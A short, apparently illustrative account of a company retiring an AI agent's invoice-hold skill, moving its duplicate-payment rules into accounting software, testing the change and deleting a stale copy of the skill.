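The IT staff move the rule into the accounting software. If two possible duplicates name different bank accounts, the software now blocks payment of both until a clerk examines them. It also rejects any hold on an invoice that a manager has approved or the company has paid. In 50 new tests, the agent overlooks the changed account twice, and the software blocks the payments both times. The agent resolves 17 of 20 ordinary tickets, so the new checks don't seem to interfere with its normal work.

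The dependency graph shows that only the weekly report depends on the invoice skill. Without that skill's instructions, agents might stop writing the notes the report uses, which would leave it incomplete. The report's owner changes it to read the list of holds directly and tests the new version. The agent keeps its permission to place holds because it still handles the tickets. The weekly trial continues without the skill, since the company now relies on the model's own ability.

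The company searches for copies and finds version 0.3 in a folder that the purchasing department's agent can read. That version predates the interface change, so any hold it managed to place would expire after seven days, and the company might then pay the duplicate. The company deletes the copy, closes all open sessions and confirms that neither agent can load any version.

The manager retires version 0.5 for the new model and records the test results, the reason and the two rules that moved into the software. The files go into the archive with all the past incident tests. The company will run those tests again, without the skill, before it next changes the model.
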